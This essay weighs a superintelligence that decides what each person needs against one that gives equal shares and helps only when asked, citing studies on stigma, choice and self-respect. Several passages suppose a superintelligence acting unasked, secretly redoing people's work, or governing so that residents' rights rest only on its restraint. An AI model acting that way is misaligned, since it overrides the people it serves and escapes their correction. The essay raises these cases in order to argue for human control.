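A city could provide the same food, housing, medicine and care under either of two designs. Under the managed design, the superintelligence decides what each person needs and provides it without being asked. Under the share design, everyone has a right to an equal share of goods and decides how to use it. The superintelligence helps people when they ask, follows their directions, and leaves some tasks for them to do for one another.

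Equal shares would be unfair to a paralysed woman if she had to pay for her care out of her share, so she should receive care on top of it. Governments assess care needs largely because care is expensive, but it would cost a superintelligence nothing. Anyone who needs lifting out of bed could therefore ask for help without describing themselves at their most helpless to an assessor.

Take a former bus driver with a bad hip. In the managed city, a machine buttons his shirt before he reaches for it, and his breakfast suits his cholesterol. In the share city, he buttons the shirt himself, asks for help with his shoes, and uses some of his share on flour because he bakes for a neighbour. This table gives one research finding for each decision that separates the two designs:

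| Decision | Managed design | Share design | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Each person according to assessed need | Everyone equally | Means-tested programmes carried 0.31 to 0.74 SD more stigma than a public pension |
| What to give | Goods the provider picks | Credit to spend | In Nairobi, 59% of people offered food used words such as "cared for", against 49% of those offered cash |
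| Whether to solve or teach | It solves every problem | It gives a hint or a solution, as he asks | People who had asked an AI for hints later solved 76% of problems alone, against 65% of those who had asked for answers |
| How much care to give | It acts before he asks | It waits for him to ask | Workers scored ChatGPT's help at 2.70 for threat when they hadn't asked for it and 2.37 when they had |
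| Who directs the care | The provider | He does, or someone he appoints | In Arkansas, 43% of younger people offered control were very satisfied with their lives, against 23% in agency care |
| What he can give back | Nothing | Tasks for other people | Work raised refugees' well-being by 0.21 units, and the same cash alone by 0.06 |

The finding about food favours the managed design, because a gift that someone has chosen for you can show care in a way that credit may not. Another weakness of the share design is that some older people in the English trial disliked managing a budget. The design should therefore let the driver hand any decision to the superintelligence for as long as he likes. He would then get much the same service as in the managed city, but he could end it.

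A designer can't add these figures up to get a total benefit, because they measure stigma, threat, satisfaction and problem solving in units that can't be converted. None of them measures self-respect. The people studied also differed greatly, and some only imagined the help.

Even effects measured in the same unit can't simply be added, because they could overlap. Suppose that letting clients choose their carers cuts rudeness from 30% to 10%, and that letting them dismiss carers does the same by removing the same rude people. Giving clients both powers would still leave rudeness at 10%. Other features are useful only in combination. Credit, for example, is of little use to a man if the provider overrules what he buys.

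Counting the rows that favour each design would be no better, because some rows rest on much stronger evidence than others. The Arkansas and refugee-camp studies assigned people at random and had real stakes, while the people who asked for hints chose to do so. The strongest reasons to prefer the share design are therefore that it lets people direct their own help and gives them something useful to do.

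### Who chose the design

The share design could be a subtler form of dependence. If the superintelligence chose it after concluding that people need to feel independent, the driver's freedom is one more thing it has given him. He would be in much the same position as the mother whose son secretly pays half her heating bill.

Telling residents why the city works as it does would remove the secrecy, but they would still depend on the provider's choice. This dependence alone need not injure their self-respect, since nobody chooses the institutions they are born into. A woman whose country's constitution is two centuries old can still regard herself as an equal citizen, partly because she and her fellow citizens can amend it. Residents of the share city would need the same power, even over changes that the superintelligence advises against. They would also need to keep it, since Schulz's retirement-home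 residents declined after they lost control over their visits.

Whether residents could have an enforceable right to a share depends on whether the superintelligence also governs. If it doesn't, a court or an elected council could order it to comply. If it does, the objection succeeds, because residents have only its own restraint to rely on and their "right" is really a favour. The ownership stake Altman proposes wouldn't solve this by itself, because owners would still need a way to enforce their claim.

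This concern still partly applies in a democracy. Danaher argues that an official who can't follow an algorithm's reasoning does little more than approve its decisions, and voters could be in the same position with a superintelligence. They would have more real influence over questions they can judge for themselves, such as what to do with an empty park, than over the design of a power grid.

### Tasks that a machine could do better

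The other objection is that tasks left for people would be a sham. Yudkowsky dismisses "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". A forum post, *the culture novels as a dystopia*, makes the same complaint about the Culture's human agents, since the Minds could build more effective ones. It also compares the Culture's people to pets.

A strong objection to keeping people in jobs whose results matter is that others could be harmed if machines would do the work better. If human surgeons lost more patients than machines did, a city that kept them operating would be letting patients die to protect the surgeons' self-respect. If machines secretly redid the surgeons' work, the surgeons' efforts would make no difference to the result, like those of the care-home resident whose napkins the staff refold in the kitchen.

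The objection is weaker when part of what someone wants is for a particular person to do the task. The Independent reports that Bostrom's examples include caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand. A machine could bake a better birthday cake than the driver's granddaughter, but it couldn't give him a cake that she had baked. Her task is real because he would lose something if the machine took it over.

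But a designer can't guarantee that people will want each other's help. The driver may be willing to wash his wife, but she may prefer a machine. A rule that reserved washing for relatives would make him useful by taking away her control over how her body is cared for. The city can leave room for people to help one another, but the person receiving the help has to be free to choose the machine.

Some tasks might feel pointless simply because the machine is always available, as Yudkowsky fears. Alexander notes that people still feel proud of climbing Everest although a helicopter could take them up, because everyone regards the helicopter as cheating. He also likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the machines won't step in, even to save a climber's life. In a milder version, a village could agree that the superintelligence won't cook on feast days. Although the villagers would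 have created the need themselves, they would still go hungry until somebody cooked.

A charity could start testing Yudkowsky's objection now with volunteers who telephone lonely patients. If the patients rated a chatbot's calls more highly, the charity could tell half of the volunteers at once and the rest at the end of the study. It could also tell some volunteers in each half that their patient had asked for a person. If the volunteers who knew about the ratings felt less useful than those who didn't, even when their patient had asked for a person, the objection would apply to some of the most personal tasks people have.
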